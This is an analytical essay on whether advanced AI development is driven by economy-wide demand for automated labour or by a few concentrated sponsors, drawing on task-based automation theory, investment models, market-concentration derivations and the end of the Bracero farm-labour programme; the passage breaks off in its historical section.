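# What Drives Advanced AI Development: Demand for Automated Work or Concentrated Investment

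## The question and the two accounts

Advanced AI development is the work of building artificial intelligence systems that can do more than earlier ones. There are two competing accounts of the economic and political causes that drive it. On the demand account, employers everywhere want work done more cheaply, and the money that they and other users spend on getting it done drives development. On the sponsor account, a few firms, investors or states drive development by their own decisions and with their own money, and customers come later, if at all.

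Which account is right affects who could control the technology. If a few sponsors drive AI development, a government that can restrain them could slow it. If demand for cheap labour across the whole economy drives it, another firm would soon replace any that stopped.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. OpenAI's GPT-4, trained in 2022, was once a frontier model but no longer is. The main input to such a model is compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run it. During training, banks of specialised chips process enormous quantities of data while a program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Developers pay for training before they have anything to sell, while inference costs rise with use. Heavy spending on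 inference therefore usually indicates current customers, though developers also run their own models in bulk for research.

Spending on chips and data centres is capital expenditure, which means spending on assets that last for years, unlike wages or electricity. Hyperscalers are companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that own very large data centres and rent them out. AI companies often quote their revenue as a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a full year. For a fast-growing firm, the run rate is much higher than the revenue it has actually received over the past year. A firm that took in $2 billion in September has a run rate of $24 billion, even if it took in only $10 billion over the previous twelve months.

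### Four senses of "drives"

The claim that something drives AI can mean any of four things, and much of the argument between the two camps arises because people switch between these meanings.

- Who pays. The money for chips and researchers may come from customers, shareholders, lenders, donors or taxpayers.
- Who decides. The people who choose what to train, and when, need not be the people whose money is at stake.
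- What return the payers expect. This may be revenue from automated work, but also a stronger market position, national power, or no return at all.
- What would stop progress if someone took it away. This is the hardest to establish, because a cause that others would at once replace is not a necessary one, however much it is doing at present.

OpenAI's history shows that these are separate questions. In *Technocalvinism*, an essay against the idea that technology follows a fixed course, Luke Drago recalls that the company began as a nonprofit on a billion-dollar donation from wealthy people who expected no return. So in its first years, donors provided the money without expecting revenue from automated work, and the people running the organisation made the decisions. OpenAI has since gained customers and investors, so the answers to the first and third questions have changed.

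People dispute the fourth. Drago adds two more choices to the list: Google's publication of the transformer paper, which described the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which most people inside the company did not expect to succeed. He thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. This follows only if nobody else would have published or released something similar a year or two later, and a list of choices does not show that.

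The opposite inference also has a gap. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that the compute for a model of GPT-4's level first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later. They take the short delay as a sign that inventions follow almost by themselves once the prerequisites are in place, which would leave little for any one firm's decision to explain. But Nvidia's revenue came from people buying chips, and measuring the delay from when enough chips existed takes that spending for granted. The dispute is over whether the spending came from ordinary customers or from a few large backers.

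### Rate and direction

The rate of AI progress is how fast systems improve, and its direction is which of their abilities improve. The same budget could fund models that operate office software unaided or models that help a nurse or a teacher do more, and whatever determines the budget's size may have little to do with how developers divide it. According to the economic theory of directed technical change, profit incentives influence both which technologies people invent and how fast they invent them.

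Separating the direction of technological development from its rate shows that some of the opponents disagree less than they seem to. Barnett and colleagues are determinists about direction, holding that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses. But they concede that attempts to steer can cause delay, and that their own company, Mechanize, faces a real choice over whether to hasten full automation or leave it to others. Drago's examples from the AI industry are mostly about acceleration, so someone could accept them all and still believe that full automation is inevitable. His disagreement with Mechanize over the order in which technologies arrive is deeper, because order determines whether tools that assist workers get a start before systems that replace them.

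A second distinction is between improving AI and using it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention (new methods that make AI more capable) from innovation (products built with those methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social spread of that use). Both accounts are about invention, but figures on how many firms use AI measure adoption. A technology can spread for years while hardly improving, or improve for years with few buyers, so rising adoption supports the demand account only if the buyers' money, or the prospect of it, finances better models.

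### The demand account

The fullest statement of this account comes from Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil of Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to automate the whole economy. They compare two ways an inventor could improve room cleaning: giving a human cleaner a better tool, such as a vacuum or a robotic arm, or building a robot that does the whole job. Human effort still limits output with the better tool because every room needs a person, whereas a manufacturer can make a thousand robots for a thousand rooms. They extend this reasoning to nearly every job and argue that, under competition, firms that see where the advantage lies will do well while the rest struggle or adapt.

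This argument is fairly persuasive about what buyers would prefer, at least for work where nobody minds the absence of a person. But even if a finished robot would be worth more than a vacuum, the argument does not explain who pays for the years before the robot works, when sponsors matter most. The essay also ends with an advertisement for software engineers. Drago emphasizes this, arguing that people who truly thought an outcome inevitable would not need to recruit for it. This objection weakens the claim that the timing is inevitable more than it weakens the claim about incentives.

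Erdil and Barnett had made a more careful case in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. They argue that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary labour across the economy, on which firms spend far more than they do on research. They therefore advise AI companies that systems able to browse the web, operate commercial software and do standard office tasks would be more profitable than systems with the reasoning of a Nobel laureate. They also report that the heads of three leading developers (Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI) have emphasised science and research instead. This is a difficulty for the demand account, at least in the short run. If the people who decide what to build think the value lies elsewhere, their view may shape the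 models for a time, and the market will correct this only later, through revenue.

The economist Robin Hanson sometimes appears on this side, and his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) supports one premise of the demand account, that suppliers are replaceable. He describes a world in which many organisations supply many AIs, each of the best has several similarly able competitors, and competition pushes suppliers to give customers more of what they want. If suppliers were not replaceable, the account's prediction that no single firm could halt development would fail. Hanson is explaining why AI systems will mostly behave lawfully, however, and he does not claim that demand for automation sets the pace of progress.

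Similar accounts also exist on the left. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2026) interprets the rise of AI as the latest stage in a long struggle between "capital's drive towards automation", workers' resistance to exploitation and society's search for autonomy. The pressure to automate is as general here as in Mechanize's essay, but it comes from class conflict, and workers can resist it.

In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Jan Kulveit objects that Mechanize's determinism rules out any change in how humanity acts at large scale. He argues that humanity is not very coordinated at present but could become more so, and that a civilisation able to form intentions could choose its path among technologies. This does not show that anyone is directing AI development now, but it does mean that an accurate description of today's incentives would not prove that humanity cannot change the outcome.

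### The sponsor account

Those who think that sponsors drive AI give three different reasons for the sponsors' behaviour, and the reasons do not stand or fall together.

Corporate strategy is one of them. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson set out the case in *Science* in 2023. *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, reports that industry increasingly dominates the three ingredients of modern AI research: computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers. That control gives companies influence over what everyone else studies. In Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, Thompson explains that universities cannot keep basic research for themselves, as they do in drug development, because a researcher cannot break a large model into modules and new functions have to build on the whole of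 it. Ahmed adds that when companies set the benchmarks, the standard tests of progress in the field, younger academics tend to follow industry's lead.

This is good evidence about who pays and who decides, but much weaker evidence about what return the companies expect. A firm that spends heavily on chips because it expects millions of paying customers looks the same in data on compute and hiring as one that spends to shut out rivals. Domination by industry also does not mean domination by one or two firms. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) describes a varied set of companies steering progress, with Google, OpenAI and Meta ahead on the main measures. The more such companies there are, and the more easily one can replace another, the closer this form of the sponsor account comes to Hanson's competitive market.

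Other writers point to the beliefs of powerful people. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in their book *Power and Progress* that technology has no fixed path, so somebody chooses one. In *Power and progress* (2023), an interview with VoxEU, Acemoglu grants that economic forces matter but adds the vision of powerful actors as a separate cause. He speaks of a "vision oligarchy", which he distinguishes from an oligarchy of wealth. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Joshua Gans singles out as their most important claim that technology has increased inequality largely because of choices by companies and other powerful actors. Their thesis is therefore mainly about the direction of technology, and it could be true even if demand alone determined the pace.

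Critics have challenged the book's history. *Book review*, on the economics blog Noahpinion, argues that the book's examples do not support a story of out-of-touch technologists inventing the wrong things, and calls the book's central claim, that society can push entrepreneurs towards technology that augments workers, "not well-supported". The second complaint, about the remedy, is that even if a vision oligarchy exists, it might be very hard for the public to redirect.

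Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, are more specific about which beliefs are involved. They ask why artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do any intellectual task that people can, became a dominant goal of the field. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, reports their answer that the goal comes largely from a cluster of ideologies that they trace back to eugenics (Jaiswal, 2025). TESCREAL is an acronym for the members of the cluster, which include transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to enhance human abilities) and longtermism (the view that the far future deserves great moral weight). As part of their case, they describe AGI as a system with "undefined" applications (Jaiswal, 2025). This bears directly on the demand account, because a product that answered an existing demand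 would normally have a defined use. The lack of one suggests that the goal came from somewhere other than customers. Defenders of the demand account can reply that generality is itself the use for a buyer who wants labour of every kind.

Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, doubts that the label is informative, because the beliefs it covers are only loosely connected. A separate problem is that showing executives hold a belief does not show that they would act differently without it, since the same actions could make them rich.

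The remaining reason is state rivalry. Governments may pay for AI, or remove obstacles to it, because they fear what a rival would do with it. The usual example is the race to the Moon, which Drago cites as a case where a government brought about technology outside normal economic incentives, during a conflict that both sides thought existential. The same motive also appears in the demand account. Barnett and colleagues argue that a nation that declines to adopt AI will quickly fall behind the rest, and they point to nuclear weapons as a technology that many countries built despite efforts to stop them. A state that backs AI for economic growth is responding indirectly to the value of automated work, whereas one that backs it for military advantage would continue even if no employer ever bought a licence.

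### Anticipated demand

A third possibility combines elements of both accounts. Investors may be spending now because of anticipated demand, which is the revenue they expect from automated work later. The Star's *The bubble risk in AI investment boom* (2025) describes investment driven by the idea that AI is a new workforce as well as a tool, and cites Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. Huang said that earlier software such as Excel and web browsers could only ever be a limited market because humans had to operate it. Software that does the work itself could compete for the money employers now spend on wages. Huang sells the chips that such investors buy, so his statement is better evidence of what investors are hearing than of what employers will pay.

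A simple calculation shows why a few investors might spend enormous sums while present customers are scarce. Suppose an investor spends C, wants a yearly return of r, and expects to receive R after t years with probability p, and otherwise nothing. The investment makes sense if p × R is at least C × (1 + r)^t. For $100 billion spent today, a 10 per cent return and a ten-year wait, the right-hand side is about $259 billion. An investor who puts the chance of success at one in five needs a payoff of about $1.3 trillion, while one who puts it at one in two needs only about $520 billion. Demand affects the size of the payoff, R, but p depends on the investor's beliefs, so people who are convinced that AGI is coming will fund projects that a more doubtful investor, looking at the same customers, would turn down.

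In that case, the sponsors pay for development and make the decisions, they expect their return to come from future employers, and each account is partly right. Ethan Zuckerman's *Why tech billionaires dream of servers in the sky* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) deliberately combines the two motives. Zuckerman sees behind the hope of AGI the old capitalist dream of a world without workers, who ask for fair pay and sometimes stop production. For someone with that dream, ideology and savings on wages are both reasons to make the same investment.

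Expectations can also be wrong. Storm (2025), in *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy*, agrees that the investment boom rests on a belief that AI will raise productivity and lift profits to unprecedented levels, but argues that this belief is mistaken. Even if he is right, the investment has already paid for real models. Expected demand can drive progress for as long as investors keep expecting it, whether or not the customers arrive. The two accounts imply different responses when expectations fall. Investors who were counting on revenue should withdraw, while a sponsor moved by conviction or by fear of a rival state should continue.

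The table lists what we would expect to see under each account alone. Some observations fit both. Skill at programming is one example, because employers pay many programmers and programming is also central to research automation, the use of AI systems to develop better AI systems.

| | Demand account | Sponsor account |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Customers' payments cover a growing share of costs; investors bridge the gap against revenue they expect | Profits from other businesses, rich backers or states carry the costs, even when forecasts of AI revenue are poor |
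| Customers | Many employers pay, renew and spend more as systems do more of the work | Sales lag behind new models, and developers may sell below cost to win users |
| Training targets | Tasks that employers already pay many people to do | Whatever the sponsor values: a defended market position, AGI and research automation, or military and cyber ability |
| A fall in investment | Progress slows, then recovers as revenue and new investors replace the old ones | Progress at the frontier slows sharply and stays slow until a sponsor returns |
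| Who could halt development | No single firm or investor; only wide agreement among states, binding buyers as well as developers | The few leading firms, their financiers or the states behind them, if they acted together |

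## Economic theory: why automation attracts investment and why investment concentrates

If demand for automated work drives AI development, the money for better AI ultimately comes from what employers save on wages. Economists usually calculate those savings one task at a time, because a job consists of many tasks and a machine may be good at only some of them.

### The task model and the break-even rule

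Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later extended, treats production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm can do with either labour or machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines. The people who did it may move to other tasks, including ones that did not exist before, so automation does not necessarily reduce total employment.

A firm decides whether to switch by comparing unit costs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, express the condition in terms of productivity and prices. Suppose a worker costs w an hour and completes a units of a task in that time, while a machine costs r an hour and completes b units. The firm uses the machine when

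r / b ≤ w / a

An insurance clerk who costs $40 an hour and settles eight claims an hour costs $5 a claim. If an AI system needs $2 of computing and $1 of human checking per claim, the insurer saves $2 on each claim.

If a machine's cost falls gradually, a firm switches when the machine costs the same as the worker, so it saves almost nothing at first. The saving grows afterwards because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate the difference at 3 percentage points a year or more in the US sectors they study. A seller of automation therefore makes its profit on tasks where the machine's cost has fallen well below the wage, leaving a saving for buyer and seller to share.

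Adapting a system to a particular workplace adds a fixed cost. If the insurer spends $200,000 on adaptation and recovers $2 per claim, it needs 100,000 claims to break even. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, an article on computer vision, gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers who each cost $48,000 a year. Checking ingredient quality takes about 6 per cent of their work, so automating it would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more workers.

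The article estimates that US firms could profitably automate only 23 per cent of their vision work, measured by compensation. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its own. But if suppliers served entire industries at competitive prices, the economy-wide share could be as high as 88 per cent. These estimates use 2022 wages and assume costly customisation. A general-purpose model that takes instructions in plain language probably needs less customisation, but scale should still matter, because only a supplier serving many employers may be able to afford to develop automation that saves each of them a little.

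### Which inventions pay

The break-even rule takes the available machines as given. The theory of directed technical change, which Acemoglu set out in 2002, also explains which machines people choose to invent. Inventors can improve the tools of one group of workers or another, and two effects influence which is more profitable. The market-size effect favours the larger group because more people will use the tool, while the price effect favours the scarcer group because what it produces sells for more.

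Which effect wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily the economy replaces one kind of labour with another as their relative price changes. Suppose there are H skilled and L unskilled workers, and call the elasticity σ. Other things equal, the return on inventing for skilled workers, relative to unskilled ones, is proportional to

(H / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

Doubling the number of skilled workers raises the relative return by about 41 per cent if σ is 2, because the market-size effect dominates, but halves it if σ is one half.

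When an invention replaces a group of workers, high pay attracts the inventor for a more direct reason, which is that the buyer no longer has to pay those wages. The potential market then depends on the group's wage bill, which is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. Two million clerks on $45,000 a year cost their employers $90 billion, while 50,000 specialists on $300,000 cost $15 billion. If both tools were equally hard to build, the one that replaced clerks would have a potential market six times as large.

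Automation can weaken the incentive to automate further, an effect the demand account tends to leave out. As displaced clerks look for other work, their wages may fall, so the next machine saves employers less. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, cheaper labour also encourages the invention of new tasks for people. Automation still continues if the cost of computing falls faster than wages. But the theory predicts that the incentive to automate will vary with the price of labour, and economists have tested this in natural experiments on wages and invention.

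### From expected savings to investment

Epoch AI has built a model that estimates how much investment the prospect of automated labour would justify. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three linked parts. In the first, money buys chips and research, which yield "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for software efficiency. In the second, effective compute automates tasks. Using more of it for training raises the share of tasks that AI can do, and using more of it for inference provides more "digital workers" for each task. If matching one person at a task takes 10^15 operations a second and the economy devotes 10^21 to it, a million digital workers are doing that task. The third part turns the work of people, machines and digital workers into output, some of which is reinvested in chips and research.

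An imaginary social planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment to maximize the value of consumption over all future years. Spending an extra dollar on chips reduces consumption now but brings about automation and the resulting higher output sooner. The planner keeps moving money into AI until the next dollar would be worth as much elsewhere.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24 per cent of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project had commitments of $500 billion. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and that full automation would transfer much of this to AI, so reaching it sooner is worth a very large investment.

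Potlogea and Ho then tested less favourable assumptions. The initial investment hardly changed when they assumed that developers could not capture all the benefits of their own research. When they also assumed even odds that AI could never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks, optimal investment fell to about 15 per cent of world output, still far above actual spending.

They could not say for certain why actual investment was so much lower. The possible reasons they give include fear of regulation or taxes, the cost of robotics, and errors in the model that investors can see. They lean towards thinking that the world is investing too little. I would put more weight on errors in the model, because it assumes that enough compute can make any task automatable and that software can replace people even at work that would need robots. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model,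 says that the default settings put 20 per cent of world output into AI immediately. It describes this as unrealistic and advises readers to treat the results as qualitative.

GATE supports, at least qualitatively, the idea that anticipated demand could justify very large spending. But the model's planner has no rivals and counts every benefit to society as its own. The technical paper acknowledges that the model leaves out market structure and strategic behaviour, so it cannot show what motivates real investors. The model also fixes the order in which AI masters tasks and lets incentives affect only the timing, so it has no bearing on the direction of development.

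### How large the prize could be

Companies would receive only part of the value that GATE's planner counts. The following calculation is an illustration of how much, and not a forecast. Suppose that employers worldwide pay $55 trillion a year in wages, that AI takes over 5 per cent of that work, and that employers pass on 20 per cent of the wages they save to AI suppliers. The suppliers then receive

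$55 trillion × 0.05 × 0.20 = $550 billion a year

The table varies each number.

| Case | Wage bill | Share automated | Suppliers' share of saved wages | Suppliers' yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $55 trillion | 5% | 20% | $550 billion |
| Smaller wage bill | $50 trillion | 5% | 20% | $500 billion |
| Little automation | $55 trillion | 1% | 20% | $110 billion |
| Much automation | $55 trillion | 20% | 20% | $2.2 trillion |
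| Low AI prices | $55 trillion | 5% | 5% | about $138 billion |
| High AI prices | $55 trillion | 5% | 50% | about $1.4 trillion |
| Low on all three | $50 trillion | 2% | 10% | $100 billion |
| High on both shares | $55 trillion | 20% | 40% | $4.4 trillion |

The wage bill is the least important uncertainty here, since the other two numbers could each be wrong by a factor of several. The suppliers' share also creates a problem for the demand account. If suppliers are easy to replace, development would be hard to stop, but competition would also push prices down and let employers keep most of the savings, leaving less money to pay for development.

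Lower prices can also raise revenue, though. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, model firms that respond to cheaper AI by redesigning their software around agents, which reason for longer and use more tools. If the price halves and usage triples, total spending rises by half. Their result requires usage to grow proportionally more than the price falls, which they derive only under certain conditions.

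### Broad automation or research automation

Erdil and Barnett use the same arithmetic to make the case for broad automation in their essay for Epoch AI. Employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so automating a twentieth of ordinary work would save about as much in wages as automating all research. Erdil and Barnett also estimate that research and development accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. Much of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that paid for it, which weakens the incentive to use AI for research.

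They expect research to be hard to automate as well. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six, including just one of the five most important, can be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involve work such as handling samples and using laboratory equipment. This argument is reasonable for medicine but applies poorly to AI research, which people mostly do on computers.

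Erdil and Barnett argue separately that progress in AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and that experiments need compute. If ideas and experiments substitute for each other only as well as labour and capital do in US manufacturing, where one estimate of the elasticity is 0.7, a shortage of chips would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had risen tenfold. They admit that nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself. In case their growth figures understate the value of research, they also test the assumption that research explains all productivity growth. They still find that a given percentage increase in research spending raises output only about half as much as the same percentage increase in labour.

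Whatever the value to society, a developer cares about the value to itself. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe an "intelligence feedback loop" in which the company with the best internal models develops the next version faster and so extends its lead. The loop continues only as long as further progress does not become harder too quickly.

Suppose a developer spends $2 billion a year on researchers and could expect a fifth of the $550 billion market. If automating its research doubled its eventual market share, its revenue would rise by $110 billion a year, many times the wages it saved. So it could prioritize automating research while agreeing with Erdil and Barnett about where customers will spend their money. But rivals have the same incentive, and if they all automate research at the same speed, their models may improve without any of them gaining a lead.

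A company that cares about ordinary customers could therefore focus on research automation, but a sponsor who wanted AGI for its own sake would make the same choice, so this focus does not show which motive a company has.

### Tasks that resist automation

The size of the economic gain from automation matters less if it is decades away. Jones and Tonetti give a reason to expect a long wait, which they call "weak links": tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the ones machines cannot do limit total output.

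In an economy of equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of one half, suppose machines start doing half of the tasks in unlimited quantities. Output doubles if the displaced workers stay out of the remaining tasks, and quadruples if they all move into them. With nine tenths of the tasks automated, output rises tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

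Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating tasks in 1950. They project that if AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry, they project that growth will explode, but not until around 2060. The numbers are preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

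GATE also includes weak links, with an elasticity of about 0.6, but its growth rates can exceed 20 per cent a year once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. So weak links alone do not determine how fast the economy grows. The main difference seems to be how quickly tasks become automatable. Jones and Tonetti base this pace on the past, while GATE lets a planner speed up automation by using vast quantities of compute. Potlogea and Ho themselves call GATE's default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely".

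Delays in income greatly reduce what investors should be willing to pay. Suppose suppliers keep 40 per cent of the $550 billion after running costs, or $220 billion a year. To an investor who wants a 10 per cent return, that income is worth $2.2 trillion if it starts now and continues indefinitely. It is worth about $850 billion if it starts in ten years and $330 billion if it starts in twenty.

Suppliers can earn money before the last task is automated, but weak links affect how much they earn. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, machines that produce more of the same things receive a falling share of income, because their output becomes cheap relative to everything else. In the economy with an elasticity of one half, if machine output doubles while total output rises by half, the machines' share of income falls by a quarter. Suppliers can avoid this by automating more tasks,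 which gives them a commercial reason to keep making AI more capable. Making existing systems cheaper might not be enough.

### How many developers a market can support

So far the argument has mostly concerned buyers. The number of sellers depends largely on fixed costs, and a short derivation shows how.

Let customers spend a total of S a year on AI services. There are N identical developers, each of which pays a fixed cost F a year to train competitive models and a cost of c for each unit it then sells. Each developer chooses how much to supply, taking the others' quantities as given. If total supply is Q, the price is S/Q, and a developer supplying q earns (S/Q − c) × q before fixed costs. Its best choice satisfies

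S/Q − S × q/Q² = c

Since the developers are identical, q = Q/N. Substituting this gives a price of cN/(N − 1), and each developer then earns S/N² before fixed costs. New ones enter as long as this exceeds F, so entry stops when S/N² = F, or

N = √(S/F)

With S at $550 billion and F at $22 billion, the market supports five developers. Quadrupling S while F stays the same only doubles the number to ten, because margins shrink as more competitors enter. If F rises in proportion to S, the number does not change.

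The economist John Sutton explained why F may well rise with S. He distinguished fixed costs that the technology imposes, such as the smallest efficient factory, from "endogenous sunk costs", which firms choose to incur in order to win customers, such as advertising or research. A larger market makes each improvement in quality worth more, so firms spend more on quality. In a simple version, reaching quality u costs F = u^β, so a higher β means that quality becomes expensive more quickly. Each developer raises its quality until the extra sales no longer cover the extra cost, which happens when

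F = (2S/β) × (N − 1)²/N³

Setting this equal to S/N² gives (N − 1)²/N = β/2, which does not depend on the size of the market. However large the market becomes, it supports three developers if doubling quality multiplies the cost by about six, and five if doubling quality multiplies it by about 84.

AI training fits this pattern fairly well, because developers spend more on compute to build better models than their rivals, and they don't have to stop at any particular size. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and observe that this growth reduces the number of developers that a market of a given size can support. They are unsure whether investment requirements or expected profits will grow faster. Under the formula above, if fixed costs tripled every year while the market only doubled, the number of developers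 would fall from five to fewer than three within three years.

They also suggest that, by simple extrapolation, models could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. If each developer had to spend $1 trillion a year, two of them would need a market of $4 trillion, close to the highest case in the table. The trend in spending could not continue unless revenue grew enormously.

### Concentration and fierce competition

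Theorists have already had to revise one forecast of concentration. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) expected a highly concentrated market with few firms because of economies of scale and of scope (one model can plan holidays and check computer code). OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead at the time. By November 2024 they described a market of "fierce competition", in which 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

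This weakens the claim that an early leader can lock others out, but it does not refute the fixed-cost argument. The 16 had passed a standard set in March 2023, and the frontier had since moved on. xAI's success shows that a new firm can catch up if its backers are willing to spend enough, but few backers can spend that much.

Fierce competition can also produce concentration. In the derivation, developers compete in quantities and keep a margin. If they sold nearly identical products and competed only on price, the price would fall to the cost of running the models, and even two developers could not recover the cost of training them. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought AI prices in 2024 were close to this point. That year, several smaller developers effectively gave up their independence while remaining separate companies in name. Microsoft, for example, hired the founders and most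 of the staff of Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal.

Korinek and Vipra compare companies entering this market to early digital platforms, which accepted losses in the hope of being among the few survivors. On that reading, companies losing money now are betting on both future demand and future concentration. But Korinek and Vipra note that chatbot users, unlike social network users, gain little when others join, so the market is less likely to settle on a single firm.

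### When a rival's progress makes a model obsolete

The derivation treats F as a cost that simply recurs every year. Zhang and Zhang offer an explanation of why it would. Customers in their model choose between AI systems partly by relative capability, so when one developer improves its model, the others' models lose value without changing at all. For the market leader, they give the rate of loss as

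δ₀ + [1 + θ(1 − 1/N)] × g

Here δ₀ is ordinary wear, g is the growth rate of the technological frontier, and θ measures how strongly customers prefer a more capable model. A developer that has fallen behind faces a further penalty. If wear is 10 per cent a year, the frontier grows by 30 per cent, θ is 2 and there are four developers, the leader's model loses value at a rate of 85 per cent a year, which removes more than half of its value in twelve months. The leader must therefore keep investing just to maintain its position. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in place.

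If the paper's model is right, high spending by a few firms is weak evidence that they have any special vision, since a leader that only wanted to keep its customers would also have to spend heavily. But the model assumes that the frontier advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. It therefore explains why developers chase progress but not what causes that progress, which is what the two accounts disagree about. The paper also claims that a rival's improvement always lowers the marginal value of a developer's own model. By the paper's own formula, this is false for a developer with more than half the market, because that value rises as the developer's share falls towards a half.

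Zhang and Zhang also show that a single winner can emerge if models learn from their users' data faster than the data goes out of date. Korinek and Vipra are more doubtful, because user data is not the main source of improvement and because, as Joshua Gans shows, a follower can catch up when the returns to extra data diminish quickly. Zhang and Zhang's simulations reproduce the mechanisms built into their model, so we cannot use them to judge which side is right about real AI companies.

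### Many buyers and few suppliers

Both accounts usually take it for granted that the buyers will remain numerous. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, ask what happens to ordinary firms as AI improves, and distinguish competence at tasks from the ability to coordinate with others. Competence raises a firm's output at any size. Coordination determines how large it can grow before meetings, lost information and conflicting aims outweigh the gains from dividing up work. In their example, if y is the average coordination ability, the best size for a firm is

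1.75/(1 − y) − 1

That gives six workers at y = 0.75 and about 57 at y = 0.97. When y is 1 or more, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so there is no best size. Copies of one AI model share the same knowledge and can pass on their work in full, so they might cross this threshold where people cannot. The market could then shift abruptly to large firms made up mostly of AI, and demand for AI would come from a few buyers.

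Imas and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, state that these results follow from their assumptions and are not forecasts. They also cite evidence that current systems are far from the threshold, including a finding that teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 per cent of benchmark tasks. In their model, more competent AI can make firms smaller before the threshold is reached, which would leave more buyers.

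In theory, widespread demand is compatible with concentrated supply as long as buyers remain numerous. S is the total spending of all employers, while the number of developers, N, depends on how S compares with the cost of competing. Millions of firms could finance AI by automating work while three or four developers did all the frontier training. Having few developers is therefore not evidence that demand is unimportant, nor is a large wage bill evidence that there will be many.

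Theory is less clear about whether another developer would replace one that stopped. In the market of $550 billion, five developers each pay $22 billion in fixed costs. If one leaves, the other four each earn about $34 billion before fixed costs, and a newcomer that restored the number to five would just break even. But if the newcomer had to pay $25 billion to match the others, because it lacked their chips, staff or automated research, it would lose money and stay out. The remaining four would then have more to spend on their own models. Whether demand makes developers replaceable therefore depends on how much more a newcomer would have to pay, and can't be determined from the number of employers who want cheaper work.

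## Evidence from earlier technologies

Because nobody can rerun the AI boom with different labour costs, economists can instead study times when workers became scarce in some places and not in others. Historians can study technologies that governments funded before there were any customers. How relevant these cases are to AI depends partly on how new each technology was. A farm may adopt an existing technique, and an inventor may create a variant of one, such as a harvester for another crop. Opening a new field is riskier because nobody yet knows which methods will work. One plausible pattern is that labour costs influence adoption and the invention of variants, while sponsors open new fields.

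### The end of the Bracero programme

Between 1942 and 1964, the Bracero agreements let Mexicans do seasonal work on American farms. The US government ended the programme in order to raise pay and employment for American farm workers. Some states and crops had relied heavily on braceros and others hardly at all, so economists can compare them.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, looked at six states, including California and Texas, where braceros had made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm labour in 1955. On average, these states lost about a third of their seasonal workers. If farms had changed nothing, wages there should have risen by about 12 per cent, or by about 3 per cent if farms had bought more equipment of the kind they already used. But wages rose no faster than in states with few or no braceros, and statistical tests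 reject both predictions. American workers did not take over the jobs in detectable numbers either.

Growers of some crops turned to machines instead. A tomato harvester that roughly doubled each worker's output had been available since the late 1950s, but few California growers used it until the braceros left, when adoption rose sharply. There was no similar rise in Ohio, where tomato growers had hardly depended on braceros. Mechanisation of cotton and sugar beet also increased more in states that had used more braceros, though the sugar beet data cover only one year after the programme ended.

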